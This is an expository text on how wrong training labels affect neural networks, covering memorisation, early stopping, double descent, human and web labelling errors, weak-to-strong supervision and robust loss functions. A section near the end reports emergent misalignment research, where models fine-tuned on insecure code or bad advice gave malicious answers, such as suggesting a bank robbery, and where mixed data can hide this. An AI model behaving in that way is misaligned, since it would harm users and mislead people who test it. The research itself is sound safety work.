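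*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) took networks that had fitted random labels and trained them further on new images with real labels. In some settings they learned the real task better than networks trained from scratch, because they had learned useful properties of the images as well as memorising the random labels. In others they did worse, because their later layers had become too specialised in the random labels.

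### How accuracy rises and then falls

*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski et al., 2017) tracked networks as they trained on data with 20 to 80% random labels. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, validation accuracy peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set, then fell as the network memorised the wrong labels. More noise lowered both the peak and the final accuracy, so even stopping training at the peak doesn't recover all the accuracy lost to noise.

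Arpit and colleagues also measured how irregular the boundaries between the predicted classes became. They calculated the share of images for which an invisible change to the pixels could change the prediction. This share rose sharply as the networks moved from learning the general rule to fitting the noise. To memorise a wrong label, a network has to treat one image differently from others that look like it, which requires a more complicated boundary.

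A network learns the general rule first because many examples share it. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) explains this order through the gradient. For each class, the gradient with respect to the network's score is p − y, where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 for the recorded class and 0 for the others. Suppose there are ten classes and 40% of the cat photographs have a wrong label, spread evenly over the other nine classes. An untrained network gives each class a probability of about 10%. Each correctly labelled cat then pushes the score for "cat" up with a strength of 0.9, and each mislabelled cat pushes it down with a strength of 0.1. Weighted by each group's share of the cat photographs, the upward push is 0.54 and the downward push is 0.04, so the network quickly learns to recognise cats.

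Once the network gives cat photographs a 60% probability of "cat", the two pushes are equal at 0.24. If the network had to give every cat photograph the same probabilities, training would stop there, and it would classify every cat correctly, including the mislabelled ones. But the loss can still fall if the network uses details that distinguish one photograph from another. The network gives a mislabelled cat's recorded class only about 4%, so each mislabelled cat now has a larger error than each correctly labelled one. The rest of the fall in loss therefore comes from learning which particular photographs are mislabelled.

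Liu and colleagues saw this sequence in a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels randomly flipped. The network at first predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled training images, but later predicted the wrong labels it had been given. They also proved that the same two stages occur in a linear classifier that separates two tight clusters of points, if the number of dimensions is slightly below the number of examples. Gradient descent first moves the classifier towards the correct boundary, and with unlimited training it memorises every wrong label. Even a linear model can therefore memorise wrong labels if it has enough dimensions to tell the examples apart.

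Deep linear networks, which stack several linear layers, offer a related explanation. According to *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021), these networks first learn the strongest correlations between inputs and outputs. A coincidence between one photograph and its wrong label produces a weaker correlation than a feature shared by thousands of cat photographs, so the network learns the coincidence late.

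Liu and colleagues' comparison of training methods gives an idea of how much label noise degrades a classifier. Their own method, early-learning regularisation, adds a term to the loss that keeps the network's predictions close to a running average of its earlier ones. This reduces the influence of mislabelled images later in training. The table compares the method with standard cross-entropy for the same ResNet.

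| Random labels | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | CIFAR-10, early-learning regularisation | CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | CIFAR-100, early-learning regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 87.0% | 91.2% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| 40% | 81.9% | 89.2% | 48.2% | 68.3% |
| 60% | 74.1% | 86.1% | 37.4% | 59.3% |
| 80% | 53.8% | 73.9% | 18.1% | 29.8% |

Both methods used the same kind of noisy data, so the difference between their accuracies is a rough estimate of how much memorisation lowers accuracy under ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, this difference grows from 4 points at 20% noise to 20 points at 80%. Even with the better method, accuracy falls well before noise reaches the 90% limit for ten classes. That limit assumes unlimited data, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images.

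### Local majorities

*The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN* (Drory, Avidan and colleagues, 2018) compares convolutional networks with a much older method, K-nearest neighbours, which gives a new image the most common label among the K training images most similar to it. This method misclassifies an image when a wrong label is the most common one among those neighbours.

As with the dog breeds earlier, several labels together are more reliable than one. With two classes and 20% random errors, a single neighbour from the right class gives the correct answer 80% of the time, and a majority vote of eleven such neighbours gives it 99% of the time. A network that has learned only the general rule resembles a classifier with many neighbours, because each prediction depends on many similar images. If a network memorises a wrong label and also gives it to new, very similar images, it behaves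 on those images like a classifier that uses only one or a few neighbours.

Drory and colleagues found that a trained network's predicted probabilities were close to the proportions of labels among the K most similar training images. If 30% of the labels in a ten-class dataset are replaced at random, about 73% of the labels near a typical cat image are still "cat" and about 3% belong to each other class. The network's output for test images had a similar distribution. The match may look closer than it is, because in one comparison the researchers chose K separately for each image, from 10 to 300, to get the best fit.

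This account explains why it matters which labels are wrong. On MNIST with 20% of labels wrong at random, the network classified nearly all test digits correctly. The researchers then clustered similar images of each digit and gave every image in one cluster the same wrong label. With 20% of the labels wrong in this way, accuracy was about 80%, because the network learned the wrong label for those clusters, like the classifier trained with every chihuahua labelled "cat". Accuracy fell by about one point for each percentage point of concentrated errors, and the network could not tolerate even a small share of them without losing accuracy.

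In these experiments, Drory and colleagues stopped training each network when its accuracy on a validation set stopped improving, because memorisation could have reduced the tolerance they wanted to measure. Their results therefore describe networks near peak accuracy, whereas Zhang and colleagues studied networks that had memorised the whole training set.

### Early stopping and regularisation

Early stopping is the simplest way to use the delay between learning and memorising. The developer checks the model on validation data during training and keeps the version that performs best. A large enough validation set still works if its label errors are purely random, but not if its labels share a systematic error with the training data.

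The theoretical guarantees for early stopping are weaker than the experimental results. Priebe and colleagues cite a proof for networks with one hidden layer, but it covers only label error rates up to 1/(4(K − 1)) with K classes. That is 2.8% for ten classes, and networks tolerate far more in practice. The benefit of early stopping also varies between datasets. Zhang and colleagues trained on ImageNet's original labels without regularisation and found that test accuracy peaked at 63.2% and ended at 59.8%. They saw no such decline on CIFAR-10 with its original labels. The ImageNet peak is slightly optimistic because they used the same test images to find it and to report it.

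An automatic rule that stops training when evaluation error first rises or levels off can stop too soon. *Double Descent Optimization Pattern and Aliasing* (2021) tested all four combinations of clean and noisy labels for training and evaluation on CIFAR-10. When both sets had noisy labels, the evaluation error fell, rose and then fell again as training continued. When only the training labels were noisy, the error sometimes stayed flat for a while near the start.

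Regularisation can slow memorisation. Arpit and colleagues compared dropout, weight decay and several ways of adding random disturbances to the network, looking for settings that made random labels harder to fit without reducing accuracy on real ones. Dropout worked best, especially when combined with training on slightly altered images that the network tended to misclassify. They tried dropout rates up to 90% and claim only that dropout limits how fast a network memorises, so their result need not conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that Inception memorised ImageNet's random labels despite dropout. With enough training, a large network may still fit the wrong labels.

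### Model size and double descent

As a neural network grows, its test error often falls, rises to a peak, and then falls again, a pattern that researchers call double descent. The peak is near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the network can only just fit every training label. Traditional statistics suggests using a small model for noisy data because it can't memorise the errors, which is only partly right for neural networks, since test error can fall again as the network grows past the peak.

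*Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) trained fully connected networks on 4,000 MNIST images and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with 0, 10 and 20% label noise. More noise raised the double-descent peak in test error and moved it towards larger networks, because a network needs more capacity to fit labels that don't follow a rule. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) reports that earlier research also found a higher peak with more noise.

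*Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) compares networks on each side of the peak. Small networks fitted most of the correctly labelled training images but almost none of the mislabelled ones, because they lacked the capacity to memorise them. The largest networks fitted all the images, but their loss changed very little when the researchers altered a training image slightly. Near the peak, a network has to distort its predictions over a wide range of inputs to fit a wrong label. Arpit and colleagues suggest that a network with plenty of spare capacity can fit the wrong labels while interfering less with what it has learned from the correct ones.

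This may be one reason larger networks did better in Rolnick and colleagues' experiments. Arpit and colleagues also found that the best network size for MNIST increased with noise, but they saw no relation between size and validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 with random labels. Moving from a small network to a medium-sized one could even reduce accuracy if the medium-sized one is close to the threshold.

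Double descent can also appear without added noise. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* found it on the standard version of CIFAR-100 and attributed it to the dataset's complexity, though wrong labels already in CIFAR-100 could also contribute. *DSD$^2$* (2023) cites similar results for ResNets.

### Newer architectures and pretrained models

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks trained from scratch. Many current image models are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them with the same kind of layers as a language model. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) trained one on CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise and measured the effective rank of the gradients, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the training examples change the weights. The rank grew for much of training, then shrank, as it did in convolutional networks.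 The gradients of mislabelled images were more spread out than those of correctly labelled images, which fits Liu and colleagues' explanation that memorisation uses directions not needed for the general rule. The link between mislabelled images and the growth in rank was weaker in the transformer than in the convolutional networks.

*Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) compared memorisation across models without adding label noise to the training data. It used memorisation scores, which measure how much a model's prediction for a training image depends on having that image in the training set. On CIFAR-100, two vision transformers had nearly the same distribution of scores as a ResNet. On CIFAR-10, their scores were slightly lower, which the paper attributes to pretraining. A model that already has good general features relies less on memorising individual images when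 it adapts to a simple task.

Pretrained language models also go through separate stages. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) summarises two earlier studies. In 2022, Tänzer and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT on noisy labels to find names in text. They identified a fitting phase, a settling phase and a later memorisation phase. In 2024, Kim and colleagues found that at noise rates of 20 to 60%, training only a small number of added weights was generally more robust than training the whole model, which they attributed to the added weights' limited capacity to memorise errors. These noise rates are well below the 89% in Rolnick and colleagues' most extreme experiment, so the results don't show whether pretrained models would tolerate that much noise.

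Models usually learn the general rule before they memorise wrong labels, but not on every task. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) trained models on arithmetic problems, some with wrong answers. The models quickly reached 100% accuracy on the training problems, but accuracy on new problems improved significantly only much later. They memorised the wrong answers faster than the correct ones, and the difference was larger when there were fewer wrong answers. This held for three training algorithms. A likely reason is that photographs of cats look alike, so a network can learn from their similarity almost at once, while arithmetic problems that look alike often have different answers. Early stopping would be a mistake on such a task because training would end after the model had memorised the wrong answers but before it had learned the rule.

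## Patterned errors from people, the web and other models

Labelling errors made by people, search engines or other models can reduce a network's accuracy far more, or far less, than random errors at the same rate. The effect depends mostly on which examples are mislabelled and whether the network can learn to recognise those examples.

### Wrong images from web searches

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, measured the effect of real web errors at fixed rates. They searched Google Images for the classes in Mini-ImageNet (100 classes from ImageNet) and Stanford Cars (196 car models). Three to five workers checked each image against its label, making about 800,000 judgements on 212,588 images. To build a training set with 40% noise, the researchers replaced 40% of the original images in each class with images that the search had wrongly returned for that class.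 They also built versions with symmetric noise, which keep all the original images.

The table shows accuracy on Mini-ImageNet for a large convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. "Peak" is the best accuracy during training, and "final" is the accuracy after training converged.

| Wrong labels | Random errors, peak | Random errors, final | Web errors, peak | Web errors, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
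| 0% | 85.1% | 83.3% | 84.7% | 82.6% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 74.0% | 82.9% | 76.1% |
| 40% | 81.6% | 61.0% | 80.7% | 74.0% |
| 60% | 80.5% | 40.9% | 78.6% | 70.3% |
| 80% | 76.1% | 19.7% | 76.3% | 64.6% |

After full training, web errors reduced accuracy much less than random errors did. Peak accuracy differed little between the two, though up to 60% noise it was slightly lower with web errors, perhaps because the web version had 50,000 training images and the random version had 60,000. When the researchers trained the same network from scratch, web errors reduced peak accuracy less too. At 40% noise, it reached 64.5% with web errors and 56.9% with random ones.

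Jiang and colleagues suggest that web errors do less harm because the wrong images resemble the right ones. A search for "ladybug" returns flies and other insects that belong to none of the 100 classes. If a network learns to call flies ladybugs, the test doesn't reveal the mistake because the test set contains no flies. Symmetric noise puts the label "ladybug" on images from the other 99 classes, all of which are in the test set. Rolnick and colleagues' networks also lost less accuracy when the mislabelled images came from outside the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

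Web images may look different from the originals, so the network could learn to distinguish them. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment using only web images, some labelled correctly and some incorrectly. Across the ten noise levels, final accuracy on Mini-ImageNet had a standard deviation of 4.6 points, compared with 5.1 in the main design and 20.5 with random errors, so the difference in style between the two sources doesn't explain the result.

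With web errors, accuracy also fell less between its peak and the end of training. At 40% noise it fell 21 points with random errors and 7 with web errors, and on Stanford Cars it never fell more than about two points with web errors. Jiang and colleagues conclude that early stopping may help less against web noise, which follows directly from these figures. Their suggestion that networks may not learn the general rule first on such data is harder to establish, because the fall would also be small if the network memorised the web errors late, as usual, and those errors did little harm to accuracy on the test images.

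With 80% random errors, the pretrained network in the table still reaches a peak accuracy of 76%, compared with 26% for the network trained from scratch. Pretraining may appear so protective here because the network had already learned Mini-ImageNet's classes from correct ImageNet labels. On Stanford Cars, which doesn't come from ImageNet, 80% random errors cut the pretrained network's peak accuracy to 16%.

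### Wrong labels from human annotators

*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) found that human errors were worse than synthetic ones. Wei, Zhu and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to relabel the CIFAR training images, with three workers labelling each CIFAR-10 image. A single worker's labels were wrong about 18% of the time, and a majority vote reduced this to 9%. The researchers also made a deliberately bad set, with 40% errors, by using a wrong label whenever any of the three workers had given one.

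For each set they made a synthetic copy with the same rates of confusion between classes. If a quarter of the trucks had the label "automobile" in the human set, a quarter had it in the copy too, but they picked those trucks at random. Any difference in accuracy should therefore come from which images within a class have the wrong labels. The table gives the test accuracy of a 34-layer ResNet trained with ordinary cross-entropy.

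| Dataset and labels | Wrong labels | Human errors | Synthetic copy | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, majority vote | 9% | 87.8% | 92.1% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10, one worker | 17% | 85.0% | 91.0% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10, worst of three | 40% | 77.7% | 86.7% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-100, one worker | 40% | 55.5% | 56.7% | 76.7% |

Workers make mistakes on images that look like another class, so their wrong labels are concentrated among similar images, where they can form a local majority. The wrong labels in the synthetic copy are scattered across the class. To test this, Wei and colleagues divided the images of each CIFAR-10 class into five clusters of similar appearance, and found that the errors differed between clusters far more than chance would explain. Their networks also memorised human errors more readily than synthetic ones, giving confident wrong predictions for more of the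 training images.

The published rates also show that the workers' errors overlapped. If the three workers had erred independently, about 44% of the images would have had at least one wrong label, but 40% did. A majority vote would have left at most 8.3% of the images with wrong labels, but it left 9%. For about 240 of the 50,000 images, all three workers gave the same label and it differed from the official one, so no vote could have recovered the official label.

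On CIFAR-100, training on human errors was only 1.2 points worse than training on their copy. One likely reason is that about half of the 100 classes showed no sign that errors depended on anything except the class. Another is that the copy reproduces the most damaging errors. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most common human label was wrong, so a network trained on either version would learn the wrong answer for a typical image of those classes. Some of the errors are also debatable. A photograph of a man holding a flatfish has the official label "flatfish", but workers tended to call it "man".

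The number of classes may itself affect how much harm patterned errors do. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) trained networks on artificial data with five input values per example. At low noise rates, errors that depended on the input did more harm than other kinds, but the difference between their effect and that of class-conditional errors seemed to shrink as the number of classes grew.

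Jiang's and Wei's results are compatible. Web errors mostly bring in pictures of things outside the tested classes, while human annotators mislabel pictures of the tested classes, especially those close to another class. The baselines also differ, since Jiang and colleagues compared web errors with symmetric noise, and Wei and colleagues compared human errors with noise that copied the human confusions.

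### Errors along the boundary between classes

*Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) tested an extreme case of this by placing the wrong labels near the boundaries between classes, a form of instance-dependent noise. It used MNIST-Fashion, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, with 35% of the labels wrong, and also varied how much of the training set was used.

| Share of training data used | Symmetric errors | Errors near the boundaries |
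|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70% | 66% |
| 10% | 82% | 77% |
| 40% | 88% | 75% |
| 100% | 89% | 76% |

With little data, symmetric errors and boundary errors had similar effects. More data averaged out the symmetric errors, but accuracy with boundary errors stopped improving at a tenth of the dataset, because further labels only reinforced the wrong boundary. Accuracy with clustered errors, which the study placed in particular regions of the data, fell in between, at 83% on the full dataset.

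Boundary errors were also the hardest to notice. At every noise rate, models trained with them had the highest accuracy on the training labels and on validation labels with the same noise, but at almost every rate these models had the lowest accuracy on clean test labels.

No training method can remove this problem in general. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, proved that when the error rate can vary freely from one example to the next, the worst-case excess error has a lower bound proportional to the average noise rate. Getting below that bound requires some clean labels or strong assumptions about the data. A particular set of human errors may be much less harmful than the worst case.

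### A weaker model as the labeller

Developers increasingly use one model's output to train another, and a model's mistakes follow from what it can't do. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when a small model labels training data for a larger, much stronger one. They chose this setup as an analogy, testable now, for a problem in AI safety, which is that people may one day have to supervise models whose work they can't fully judge.

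The experiment has three steps. The researchers first fine-tune a small model on correct labels, which means that they continue the training of a pretrained model on data for a particular task. This small model labels new examples. They then fine-tune a large model on those labels, and finally fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels to find its ceiling. The share of the performance gap recovered is

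(weak-to-strong accuracy − weak accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − weak accuracy)

Suppose the small model is right on 60% of questions and the large model's ceiling is 90%. If the large model reaches 75% after learning from the small one, it has recovered half of the gap.

This ratio helps show what kind of noise the labels contain. In the example, 40% of the labels are wrong. If the errors were random flips, a large enough training set would bring the student close to 90% accuracy. If the student learned all of the supervisor's errors, it would stay at 60%. A recovery of one half means it learned part of the pattern in those errors, although too little data or too much training can also lower the figure.

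Burns and colleagues tested pretrained models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language classification tasks, chess puzzles and the data for ChatGPT's reward model. The student consistently did better than its supervisor. When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 on the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap. Adding a loss term raised this to nearly 80%. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the term as reinforcing the student's confidence in its own predictions. Students recovered particularly little of the gap on reward modelling, and no method worked well in every setting.

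Burns and colleagues describe a weak model's errors as instance-dependent and much harder to deal with than uniform noise. The student may still avoid copying them if it already learned the task in pretraining, because the labels then only need to show which task to perform. They also warn that their results may be too optimistic. A strong model may have no internal features that predict a small model's errors, which would make those errors hard to copy. Future models will have been trained on a great deal of text about how people think and err, so they may imitate human mistakes much more easily.

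Later work has mostly confirmed that the supervisor limits the student's performance. In *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024), on an image benchmark where the student's ceiling was 74%, the student recovered much of the gap to that ceiling when the supervisor was already close to it, and steadily less as the supervisor got weaker. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derived upper and lower bounds on the student's error that depend on the weak model's accuracy and calibration. It also advises against training the student for too long, because the student then overfits the supervisor's errors.

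### Fine-tuning on wrong answers

Chatbots also learn from complete example answers, where a single wrong example contains many wrong words. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o on 6,000 answers about finance, health, law or programming. They varied the share of wrong answers from 10% to 90%, and a language model graded the fine-tuned models' answers to 100 new questions in each field. The table shows the runs with obviously wrong training answers. It gives the share of graded answers that were dangerous or harmful, and for programming it also includes poor ones.

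| Wrong training answers | Finance | Health | Law | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-4o without fine-tuning) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| 25% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% | 7% | 6% | 10% |
| 75% | 52% | 52% | 37% | 29% |
| 90% | 73% | 73% | 87% | 49% |

When a quarter of the training answers were wrong, the model gave almost no more bad answers. It broke down somewhere between 50% and 75%, roughly as majority learning would predict. Yet according to the paper's abstract, 10 to 25% incorrect data "dramatically" degrades performance, while according to its results section the effect is insignificant. Two of the three authors work for Invisible Technologies, a company that supplies training data.

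The fine-tuned models looked much worse on one measure, even with only 10% wrong answers in the training data. In finance, GPT-4o gave 89 excellent answers without fine-tuning and 16 after training with 10% wrong answers. But it gave 17 after training with 50% wrong answers, so errors can't be the main cause. Fine-tuning itself probably accounts for most of the drop, perhaps by teaching a plainer style, though the study has no model fine-tuned only on correct answers to test this.

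### Wrong answers that change behaviour elsewhere

In early 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and also found it in models trained on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Training on correct advice about the same subjects did not have this effect.

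Wang and colleagues then mixed right and wrong answers in a training set of fixed size. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, while mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the code was insecure. Ouyang and colleagues found a higher threshold for finance. The model gave no misaligned answers when 50% of the training data was wrong, and between 5 and 10% of its answers were misaligned when 75% was wrong. They found no misaligned answers at any share of wrong code. Their test may have missed rare cases because they set the model to give its most likely answer.

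Wang and colleagues propose an explanation based on personas. A language model learns from its pretraining text to imitate many kinds of speaker, some of them malicious. If the training answers are consistently bad, the model can lower its loss on all of them at once by shifting towards a speaker who would give such answers, and that speaker behaves badly on other subjects too. Unlike random mistakes, which push the model in many directions, these answers all push it in the same one.

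The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into separate features, and found a feature that is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. When they amplified it in the original GPT-4o, the model gave misaligned answers. When they suppressed it in the misaligned models, those models gave such answers less often. The feature was already more active when only 5% of the training answers were wrong, although the models showed no misalignment in behavioural tests at that level.

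These thresholds may not apply to ordinary mistakes. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the wrong answers, so the whole set reads like the work of an adviser who means to mislead, a common character that honest errors by many different people lack. The effect was also easy to reverse, since 35 training steps on secure code, with four examples in each, almost eliminated the misalignment from insecure code.

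Mixing in harmless data is less reliable. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) added unrelated chat data to bad financial, medical and sports advice. This reduced misalignment slightly in some cases but never removed it, and the subject of the advice mattered far more than the mixing. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that mixing can also hide the problem. It trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with helpful, harmless behaviour, then tested it with instructions that resembled the coding data. Misaligned answers to these tests became more common as the share of insecure code rose, though on some questions they peaked at an intermediate share or appeared suddenly above a threshold. DeepSeek-V3.1 also showed the effect of mixing. Tests without the coding context can therefore miss misalignment caused by the bad data.

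### Equal error rates, unequal damage

When 40% of the Stanford Cars labels were wrong, Jiang and colleagues' network, trained from scratch, finished with 76.9% accuracy if the errors came from the web and 37.2% if they were random. When 75% of the finance answers in the training data were wrong, Ouyang and colleagues' model gave dangerous advice 52% of the time if the errors were obvious and 6% if they were subtle. Which type of error does more harm can also depend on what is measured. When 90% of the finance answers were wrong, subtle errors led to more misaligned answers to unrelated questions than obvious errors did (39% compared with 23%).

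A lower error rate doesn't guarantee a better dataset. Wei and colleagues' majority-vote labels for CIFAR-10 were 9% wrong and lowered the network's accuracy by 5.1 points, while the synthetic copy of one worker's labels was 17% wrong and lowered it by 1.9 points. Per wrong label, the human errors reduced accuracy about five times as much.

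## Losses that tolerate wrong class labels

A robust loss is a training loss that wrong labels affect less than they affect cross-entropy. Some robust losses limit how much an implausible label can change the network's weights. Others correct for error rates that the developer knows or has estimated. On image datasets with artificial errors, such losses have raised accuracy by ten points or more, but on a large dataset with natural errors the gain was about two points at most.

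### Why cross-entropy is vulnerable

Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, compare cross-entropy, −log p, with the simpler loss 1 − p, where p is the predicted probability of the recorded label. The two gradients have the same direction, but the cross-entropy gradient is 1/p times as large. A label with a predicted probability of 1% therefore gets 50 times the weight of one with 50%. On clean data this speeds up learning, because low-probability labels mostly belong to examples that the network hasn't learned yet. On noisy data, once the network has learned the general rule, it assigns low probabilities to the wrong labels, so they get the most weight.

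The gradient with respect to the network's score for the recorded class shows the same difference. Its size is 1 − p for cross-entropy and p(1 − p) for the simpler loss, where p is the probability the network gives that class. At p = 1%, these are 0.99 and about 0.01.

### The symmetry condition

Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, worked out when a loss has the same minimum on noisy labels as on clean ones. Let L(k) be the loss on an example if its recorded label is k. The symmetry condition is that the losses over all K possible labels add up to a constant, whatever the network predicts:

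L(1) + L(2) + … + L(K) = C

Now suppose that the noise is symmetric, with error rate η. The recorded label is the correct one, y, with probability 1 − η, and each of the K − 1 wrong labels with probability η/(K − 1). The condition says that the losses on the wrong labels add up to C − L(y), so the expected loss is

(1 − η)L(y) + [η/(K − 1)] [C − L(y)] = [1 − ηK/(K − 1)] L(y) + ηC/(K − 1)

The last term is the same for every network, so it can't affect which network is best. The factor in front of L(y) is positive as long as η is below (K − 1)/K, the point where the correct label stops being the most common. Below that point, the network with the lowest expected loss on noisy labels also has the lowest on clean labels. With two classes the factor is 1 − 2η, the signal factor from earlier, and with ten classes and 40% wrong labels it is 0.56. Noise still makes learning slower, because Ghosh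 and colleagues' bound on the excess error for a finite dataset is multiplied by one over this factor.

Cross-entropy doesn't meet the condition. With ten classes, its losses add up to 23 when the network gives every class the same probability, and the total grows without limit as any probability approaches zero.

Mean absolute error does meet the condition. This loss adds up the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the recorded class and 0 for the rest. If the model gives the recorded class probability p, that class contributes 1 − p and the other classes together contribute another 1 − p, so the loss is 2 − 2p. The predicted probabilities sum to 1, so the losses for all K possible labels add up to 2K − 2.

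In the earlier example with 40% of cat photographs mislabelled, cross-entropy is lowest when the network gives "cat" a probability of 60%, while mean absolute error is lowest at 100%. Once the network is that confident, a mislabelled cat photograph hardly affects training with mean absolute error, because the gradient shrinks with the probability of the recorded label, which is close to zero.

The guarantee is weaker for other kinds of noise. For class-conditional noise, the proof requires the correct label to be more common than any single wrong one in every class. It also requires that some network reach zero loss on clean labels, a condition that Ghosh and colleagues call restrictive. If the error rate varies between examples but the errors still spread evenly over the wrong classes, the clean loss can rise by a limited factor, at most three with ten classes and a highest error rate of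 60%. No version of the proof covers a case like the chihuahuas all labeled "cat".

The guarantee also applies to the expected loss, not the loss on a finite training set. A network that memorises every recorded label, including the wrong ones, has a mean absolute error of zero on its training data. Mean absolute error slows memorisation, but memorising wrong labels still lowers the training loss.

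In tests with a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, mean absolute error and cross-entropy both gave 78% accuracy when trained on clean labels. With 60% wrong labels, accuracy was 53% with mean absolute error and 31% with cross-entropy. Squared error also reached 53%, although it doesn't meet the symmetry condition. Its sum over all possible labels stays within fixed bounds, which may have been enough to make it robust on CIFAR-10. But on three of the study's four text datasets, squared error did about as badly as cross-entropy or worse.

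### Slow training with many classes

An untrained network gives each of K classes a probability p of about 1/K. At that point, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the recorded class's score has magnitude 1 − p, which is 0.9 for ten classes and 0.99 for a hundred. For mean absolute error, the magnitude is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.18 for ten classes and only 0.02 for a hundred. Such small gradients protect against wrong labels late in training, but at the start they apply to correct labels too.

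A loss can have the right minimum and still perform poorly because training doesn't get near it. Zhang and Sabuncu trained a ResNet with mean absolute error on the clean CIFAR-100 labels, and its best test accuracy in 2,000 passes over the data was 38.3%. With cross-entropy, the same network reached 39.9% after seven passes. They also found that a 34-layer ResNet did worse with mean absolute error than with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 at every noise rate they tried, the opposite of the result for the smaller network.

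### Compromises between the two losses

Zhang and Sabuncu's generalized cross-entropy is

(1 − p^q)/q

where q lies between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, the formula turns into −log p, and at q = 1 it is 1 − p, which is half the mean absolute error. The push on the score of the recorded class is p^q(1 − p). The table shows this push at q = 0.7, the value they used in their main experiments.

| Probability of the recorded label | Cross-entropy | Generalized cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | Half the mean absolute error |
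|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Generalized cross-entropy nearly meets the symmetry condition. With ten classes and q = 0.7, the losses over all labels always add up to between 11.4 and 12.9. Noisier labels need a higher q to prevent memorisation, but on clean labels a higher q lowers accuracy. Zhang and Sabuncu also tested a truncated version, in which the loss is constant when p, the probability the model gives to the labelled class, is below 0.5, so those examples have no influence on training. Because almost every example starts below that threshold, they trained on the full dataset first and later dropped the examples that were still below it.

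Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels*, started from a different problem. With 40% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, their network scored above 90% on an easy class but only about 60% on a hard one, so it was failing to learn some classes as well as memorising errors. Their loss adds a reversed cross-entropy, in which the prediction and the label swap places. The reversed formula contains the logarithm of zero, which they replace with a negative constant A. It then simplifies to −A(1 − p), so symmetric cross-entropy is

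−α log p − βA(1 − p)

When A, the value substituted for log 0, is −2, the reversed part of symmetric cross-entropy equals the mean absolute error. "Symmetric" here refers to swapping the labels and predictions. The combined loss doesn't meet the symmetry condition, because its ordinary cross-entropy part doesn't.

The constants matter a lot. For CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues used α = 0.1, β = 1 and A = −4, which gives −0.1 log p + 4(1 − p). A label with a probability of 1% then gets about 0.13 times the push of one with 50%, almost the same ratio as for generalized cross-entropy. For CIFAR-100, they used −6 log p + 0.4(1 − p), which gives a ratio of 1.9, compared with 2.0 for plain cross-entropy. This loss is therefore close to cross-entropy multiplied by six, and some of its advantage may come from the larger scale. They tested scaled-up cross-entropy only on CIFAR-10, where it didn't help.

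*Normalized losses* meet the symmetry condition more directly. *Normalized Loss Functions for Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) divides the loss on the recorded label by the sum of the losses on all labels, so the normalized losses for all the labels always add up to 1. But a normalized loss on its own underfits, as *Active Negative Loss* (2024) notes. One reason is that the loss can fall without any improvement on the recorded label. For example, if the network gives the recorded label a probability of 50% and divides the rest equally among nine other classes, normalized cross-entropy is 0.026. If it keeps the recorded label at 50% but moves nearly all of the rest to a single wrong class, leaving one in a million for each of the other eight, the loss drops to 0.006.

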